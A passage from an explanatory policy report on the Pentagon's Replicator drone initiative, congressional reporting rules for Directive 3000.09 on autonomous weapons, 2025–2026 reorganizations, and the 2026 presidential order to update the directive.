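Senate appropriators agreed to use the money the Department of Defense had identified, and wrote it into the 2024 defense appropriation instead of waiting for four committees to debate the transfer. Congress passed the appropriation in March 2024, nearly six months into the fiscal year. The accompanying explanation listed Replicator's share as "more than $200,000,000" without identifying the budget lines that held it. In May the department put Replicator's funding at about $300 million from the appropriation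 and about $500 million for the year, including money from other sources.

The gap between the two appropriation figures was partly deliberate. Hicks and Sherman write that the department and Congress agreed to publish only an approximate total, lower than the real one, because individual budget lines would have shown which kinds of drone Replicator was buying first.

On March 11, 2024, Hicks announced that Replicator would cost about $1 billion over two years, split roughly equally between them. Congress then extended the previous year's funding instead of passing a regular defense appropriation for 2025. In July 2025, it included $500 million for attritable autonomous systems in a separate budget law, which Hicks and Sherman take to be the missing second half of the $1 billion.

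They do not indicate whether any of the briefings covered the directive. Members with access to classified details may well have asked which weapons needed senior review and received a full answer.

### Three laws on reporting

While Replicator was under way, Congress also began to require information about the directive itself, through provisions in the annual defense policy laws passed in December 2023, 2024 and 2025. None of the three provisions mentions Replicator. The Congressional Research Service summarizes one of them, section 251. The other two are *Reports on approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapon systems* and *Notification of waivers under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*.

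| | Section 251, FY2024 NDAA | Section 1066, FY2025 NDAA | Section 1061, FY2026 NDAA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A change to the directive | The calendar | A waiver under the directive |
| Deadline | 30 days | December 31, 2025, then every year until the end of 2029 | 30 days after the waiver |
| Contents | What changed and why | Lists of lethal autonomous weapons approved, waived, under review and not approved, with dates for approvals and waivers | The reason for the waiver, the weapon or technology it covers and how long it should last |
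| Classification | The Congressional Research Service mentions no rule | Unclassified, with an optional classified annex | Unclassified, with an optional classified annex |

Under Section 251, the department had to notify Congress only if it changed the text of the directive, so it could approve or grant waivers for any number of weapons without giving notice.

Section 1066 requires almost exactly the information that officials had been refusing to give reporters. Its four lists, even if empty, would help distinguish between the possibilities those refusals left open, including that senior officials had turned down requests. The first report must cover all earlier periods that the Secretary of Defense considers relevant. These should include Replicator's two years, but the Secretary could leave them out.

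The lists, however, omit weapons that were exempt from review to begin with. They cover only weapons that officials have reviewed, are reviewing or have excused from review by waiver. If the Switchblade 600 counts as semi-autonomous, the department could leave out more than half of Replicator's systems and still submit a complete report. Congress would not learn how officials had decided that the weapon was semi-autonomous, a decision that may matter more for Replicator than the reviews themselves. The law also leaves "lethal" undefined, and although its title refers to deployment, the lists do not have to show whether or where the military has deployed a weapon.

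The law requires the department to report to the congressional defense committees but does not require it to publish anything. Even an unclassified report can stay with the committees, and the annex could contain the names of the weapons. The Congressional Research Service described section 1066 in March 2026, nearly three months after the first report was due, and again in April, in *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). Neither paper cited a submitted report or gave a number. The March paper still said that senior officials had not publicly confirmed whether the United States was developing lethal autonomous weapons or already had them. This suggests that the department had not published a list of approved ones, but it does not show whether the committees received a report.

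Section 1061 came too late to require notice of a waiver during Replicator's original two years, although the first section 1066 report should include any such waiver. For later waivers, section 1061 is the stronger law because Congress learns of each one within a month instead of up to a year later, and the requirement has no end date.

It also amended section 1066 to require that the annual lists include any weapon that failed its legal review and any weapon whose legal review the department waived. The 2023 revision had made such waivers possible.

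### Replicator 2

On September 27, 2024, Austin ordered a second effort, to counter small drones that threaten American forces. His memorandum, *Replicator 2 Direction and Execution* (2024), called for much better protection of the most important bases and concentrations of troops within 24 months of Congress approving the money. Hicks and Grady were to oversee the plan, and DIU's director was to run it with the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment, another of the directive's approvers. Austin expected the effort to help overcome problems with "authorities" and "policies," among other things, but did not mention the directive. In August 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth moved Replicator 2's resources to a new counter-drone task force, JIATF 401, which announced its first Replicator 2 purchase in January 2026.

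Many of these defenses could probably skip senior review, although this is an inference from the directive's text. Drones are equipment, so a supervised gun or interceptor that shoots only at drones would fit the exemption for defending bases against sudden or massed attacks. A jammer that only breaks a drone's radio link would fit the exemption for non-lethal force. The same reasoning applies to the counter-drone systems in Replicator's first tranche.

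The exemption for defending bases would not cover every design. A defense that also fired at the people launching the drones would need review, and so would an interceptor that nobody could call off. It is less clear whether the exemption would cover an autonomous gun that shot down a single drone filming an American base from overhead, a problem that Hicks and Sherman note is common in the United States. The gun might be defending the base, but not obviously against an attack, let alone a sudden or massed one.

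## Replicator's handover and the order to rewrite the directive, 2025 and 2026

### How many systems arrived

Hicks left office on January 20, 2025, about seven months before Replicator 1's deadline. In her last major speech as Deputy Secretary, she said the initiative was still "on track to meet our stated goal." The Trump administration continued it. Hegseth told Congress in 2025 that Replicator 1 had made "enormous strides toward delivering and fielding" thousands of uncrewed systems, and that the next budget would pay for thousands more. In the passage Hicks and Sherman quote, he did not say how many had arrived.

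The closest thing to a count in their history comes from a former military official at DIU who left the department in June 2025. That August he said publicly that "hundreds" of systems had reached troops by the time he left, and that thousands more were on contract and "still rolling off the assembly line."

These figures suggest but do not prove that Replicator missed its August 2025 goal. Deliveries began around late May 2024. If "hundreds" means fewer than 1,000 and "multiple thousands" means at least 2,000, meeting the goal required more deliveries in the last two or three months than in the whole previous year. Manufacturers can sometimes speed up that much once a production line is running. But in September 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Replicator 1 had moved to a new organization, partly because of "delays." Hicks and Sherman, who by then knew only what was public, write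 that they cannot say whether the initiative reached its goal on time, and that it may have done so since.

Even a firm count of deliveries would not show how many weapons should have passed the directive's second review, which is required before fielding rather than before delivery. Troops can receive a weapon and use it in exercises before senior officials approve it for operations. In December 2025 the commander of Indo-Pacific Command, Replicator's main customer, said that the initiative was "very much alive" and that his forces were "exercising to it live" in secure spaces. Those exercises could have involved weapons that were already approved, exempt from review, or still awaiting a decision.

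From their own reading of the budget lines, Hicks and Sherman estimate that the July 2025 budget law put $4 billion to $8 billion into expanding the kinds of systems that Replicator 1 had bought. They do not expect the department to confirm this figure. In November 2025, Army Secretary Daniel Driscoll said the Army wanted at least a million drones within two to three years. The directive's review covers a type of weapon, not each unit, so buying more copies of an approved drone adds no work for the reviewers, though buying many different drones or changing their software often might.

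### Who runs the drones now

The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), under Special Operations Command, took over Replicator 1. Emil Michael, who as Under Secretary for Research and Engineering is one of the approvers under the directive, said in September 2025 that "Replicator will continue."

Less than a year later, Hegseth put DAWG under a new official. His memo of June 29, 2026, the Department of War's *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems*, created a single manager for nearly all of the military's drones, its defenses against enemy drones and the software that coordinates swarms. (The Department of Defense has used Department of War as a secondary name since September 2025.) DAWG's staff stayed where they were, but the manager began directing its missions and money. The memo excludes major acquisition programs, and Inside Unmanned Systems'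 *Pentagon Consolidates Unmanned Systems Under New Portfolio Manager* lists the Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft among the exclusions.

Several of the memo's provisions affect how Directive 3000.09 would work, though the memo does not mention it. The manager is the portfolio's "milestone decision authority", the official who decides when a program may enter formal development, and the directive's first review must be complete by then. The manager also decides when systems are ready for mass production and can halt the fielding of any of them. The memo does not remove the senior review, so a covered drone would need both the manager's decision and the senior officials' approval.

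A new executive board gives the officials who review autonomous weapons a larger role in running the drone programs than they had under Hicks. The Deputy Secretary, who can waive the review, chairs the board. Its members include the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs and the under secretaries for research and for acquisition. Three of the four officials who approve autonomous weapons therefore help to direct the portfolio that produces many of them. The memo does not list the fourth, the Under Secretary for Policy, as a member, but the Deputy Secretary can add people. Only one of the four, the Vice Chairman, helped to lead Replicator.

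The board could make reviews better informed, because its members would see test results and production problems early. It also leaves the policy office as the only approver without a formal part in delivering drones. Under the memo, the Under Secretary for Policy remains "the lead for policy" but must coordinate all policy on uncrewed systems with the manager, who must coordinate with the under secretary on revisions to "autonomy policy." Because the 2023 directive came from the policy office, the new manager would presumably have a say in rewriting the rules for the manager's own weapons.

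The memo also addresses DIU's lack of authority to classify information, which had slowed Replicator's announcements. Once the department delegates that authority, the manager will decide what is secret across the portfolio. The manager also leads discussions with Congress about developing and fielding these systems. The people responsible for delivering the drones will therefore have more influence over what outsiders learn about them, although the department must still by law report approvals and waivers.

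When the department released the memo, a spokesperson would not say whether it had an interim manager, DefenseScoop reported in *Hegseth realigning DOD’s scattered unmanned and autonomy work under new drone boss*. On August 5 the Navy created a similar post for its own robotic systems and intends whoever holds it to work with the department's manager, according to its *Department of the Navy Establishes Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager* (2026).

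Another reorganization followed within months, when Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on September 30, 2026. A four-star officer is to lead the command, which is to have "service-like authorities" for bringing drones and robots into the whole force. Owen West took leave as DIU's director to run Project Agincourt, the team preparing the command, with Max Strasiser, a senior enlisted Navy SEAL. Vincent (2026), in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the department needs legislation to establish the command and is aiming for October 1, 2027.

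In a memo issued on November 30, West and Strasiser said they planned to consult Congress by the end of December about the command's acquisition powers and to send the president a nominee for commander by January 7, 2027. If Congress does not act, they wrote, the defense secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary" (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). Neither of Vincent's articles mentions the directive or explains how the command will share its work with the portfolio manager.

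The directive could matter most to how the command intends to work. Hegseth said the command would "fuse procurement with operations at scale," letting troops, engineers and entrepreneurs "rapidly iterate" together. If engineers revise a drone's software every few weeks alongside the unit using it, someone has to notice which revisions are substantial enough to require a new review. Hegseth's plan to move decisions closer to frontline units makes it less clear who would do this.

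### The order to update the directive

President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 on June 5, 2026. It requires the defense secretary to "issue an update" to the directive within 90 days, by September 3, and requires the directive "to be reviewed annually." The stated reasons are to keep up with "rapidly evolving capabilities" and to ensure that the military adopts AI systems that "respect the chain of command and operational authorities."

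The order requires only that the new text be consistent with the memorandum's general policy on AI. It does not specify any changes or mention the definitions, the senior review, the exemptions or the waiver. The general policy could support either a looser directive or a stricter one. One part calls for "eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment," and the White House memorandum also accuses earlier administrations of imposing "undue bureaucracy." An official who considered the senior review a barrier could cite both phrases. Another part of the policy requires AI to be reliable, robust, steerable, controllable and rigorously tested. These requirements are much of what the senior review checks.

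The memorandum defines "controllability" as the ability to monitor a system's operation and results "and take corrective action as needed," which might even be stricter than the 2023 directive. As Horowitz reads it, the directive allows a missile that searches for its own target and cannot be recalled after launch. The new definition, read literally, would make such a missile hard to justify. A looser reading would let corrective action come later, for example by withdrawing that type of missile from service after a failure.

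Nguyen and Horowitz note in the introduction to *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* that the memorandum places accountability for AI within the military chain of command rather than with external regulators. In that respect it resembles the existing directive, whose reviewers all work for the department. The memorandum creates no rights that outsiders can enforce, so an advocacy group could not use it to sue over a missed deadline.

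The department does not appear to have published a revised directive by early December 2026, three months after the deadline. It may be late, or it may have finished a revision without releasing it. The 2023 version was cleared for public release, but the memorandum does not require the new version to be. The memorandum also provides for a classified annex on sensitive issues. The department must notify the congressional defense committees within 30 days of any change to the directive, so if Hegseth had signed an update on September 3, they should have known by early October.

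The 2023 text remains the policy until a new version replaces it. The yearly review could matter more than the first update. The 2012 version lasted a decade, and in that time some of the department's leaders misunderstood it. Annual reviews would let officials correct such confusion sooner and also give them a regular chance to widen an exemption.

### How much needed changing

Noah Tan argued in Just Security in July 2026 that the directive's definitions need an update, not an overhaul. His example of the scattered tank formation supports this. The categories still work when an operator picks one tank or tells a drone to find any tank. They are harder to apply when the operator picks a specific group of tanks that scatters before the drones arrive. A revision could address this by saying how long an operator's selection lasts and how far the group may disperse, while keeping the distinction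 between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons.

A seemingly minor change to a definition can also let many weapons skip review. If the update counted "all armored vehicles in this valley" as a specific target group, for example, a drone that hunted them there would become semi-autonomous and no longer need senior review, even though the review requirement itself had not changed.

Horowitz was less worried. He told NOTUS, for its mid-June article *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that his office had drafted the 2023 version to adapt to new technology, and that he trusted the military to put reliability first in the weapons it deploys. He has a point, since commanders have little use for a drone that may miss its target or attack their own troops. But the incentive is strongest for the people who will use the weapon and weaker for an office that has to deliver thousands by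 a deadline. The review also covers more than reliability. A drone could hit exactly what its software selects and still leave too little room for human judgment about whether to attack. Horowitz seemed to accept that this judgment needed separate protection, because he urged Congress to pass a law on the human role in decisions to use force.

### Gallego's questions

A week after Trump signed the memorandum, Sen. Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, warned Hegseth in a letter that a rushed update could weaken testing and human judgment, and lead to weapons that killed American troops or civilians in the countries hosting them (Gallego 2026). He also argued that after such an accident, the host country might withdraw permission for American forces to use its bases or airspace, so an adversary could gain by tricking a hastily fielded weapon into causing one.

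He asked six questions and wanted answers by June 26. They covered:

- how the updated directive would prevent friendly fire
- whether the department had assessed that adversaries might exploit accidents to weaken US access to bases
- how it was balancing speed against enemy manipulation
- what safeguards protected civilians in host countries
- whether allies had been briefed on autonomous weapons in their territory
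- who was responsible for limiting civilian harm, and whether DAWG had staff dedicated to it

In his last question, Gallego linked the rewrite to Replicator's successor, DAWG, and he sent a copy of the questions to its director, Lt. Gen. Stephen Marks. Gallego did not ask whether the senior review would be kept or how many weapons had been through it, so the department could have answered all six questions in full without revealing whether it had reviewed any Replicator weapon. He had received no reply when he spoke to NOTUS the following week, but his deadline had not yet passed.

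### "Always in the loop"

In a statement to NOTUS, an unnamed department official said the department follows the law and its own policies, which include keeping a human "always in the loop for critical operational decisions." The official added that, according to Directive 3000.09, a human operator "has always been in the loop" when the department uses autonomous capabilities.

The 2023 directive does not require a person to approve every attack. If it did, it would have little need for a separate category of autonomous weapons or a senior review of them. Two months before the official's statement, the Congressional Research Service (2026) had told Congress that the human judgment requirement "does not mean" these systems operate with a human in the loop. Kumar had made the same distinction in February 2024, while DIU was choosing how to apply the directive to Replicator.

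A more generous reading is that "critical operational decisions" means the decision to launch a weapon or send it into an area. A person would then be in the loop even if the weapon later picked its own target. That fits the directive, but it stretches "in the loop," which most people take to mean approving each attack. The claim that an operator "has always been in the loop" could also be about past practice. But the directive does not record that, and the department has long used supervised defenses such as Phalanx that can fire without an operator's approval.

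The mistake affects the argument over the rewrite. Gallego told NOTUS that allowing AI "to take humans out of the kill chain" would make it easier to go to war. The 2023 text already allows weapons that select their own targets, but someone who believed the official's statement would expect an update to remove humans by deleting a human-in-the-loop rule, and might be reassured if the new text didn't mention one. A better test of the update would be whether it keeps the reviews, the limits on time and area, and the requirement for human judgment.

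### Bills to put the directive into law

The department can rewrite its own directive, subject to the president's orders. In its paper on the Pentagon's dispute with the AI company Anthropic, the Congressional Research Service listed options for Congress, including making the directive's requirements law and requiring more notifications about autonomous weapons and AI models.

The Senate Armed Services Committee's version of the annual defense bill for 2026 would forbid the military to use AI to decide whether to launch a nuclear weapon. It would also forbid using AI to plan attacks without "appropriate levels of human judgment." This would extend the directive's phrase from designing weapons to planning attacks, including with software that only recommends targets. But NOTUS points out that the bill does not explain what such judgment would look like. Putting the phrase into law would prevent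 the department from dropping it but would not make it easier to tell when someone had violated it.

The bill would also put some of the directive's testing rules for fully autonomous weapons into law. The department would have to report incidents involving these weapons and share details of its AI safety tests with Congress. Sen. Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat behind some of the provisions, said lethal decisions "require a conscience, not just an algorithm." Under existing laws, Congress learns which weapons officials have approved or excused from review. Incident reports would add evidence about how weapons perform after approval, though they might not cover semi-autonomous loitering munitions, which the existing reports can also leave out.

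The HALO Act and a bill from Senators Coons and Reed would also write parts of the directive into law. One bill before Congress, S. 4697, would define "semi-autonomous weapon system" in law. That could prevent the department from quietly changing the definition so that more drones skip review, at least for the purposes of the bill. The bill also refers to the department's 2022 strategy for responsible AI "as in effect on January 1, 2025," so later changes to the strategy would not change what the bill means. Congress could use the same wording to fix the 2023 directive in place.

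The objection to any of these laws is that they would be slow to change. Sen. Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, told NOTUS that a policy on this technology could be outdated six months after its adoption. That is a good reason to keep technical test standards out of a statute, but a weaker reason to leave out the senior review, which requires certain officials to take responsibility for a weapon whatever technology it uses.

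The committee had approved its provisions by the summer, according to the title of the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. Congress had still not finished the annual defense bill on December 3, 2026, when The Washington Sun reported that members were considering adding stricter controls on AI chip exports.
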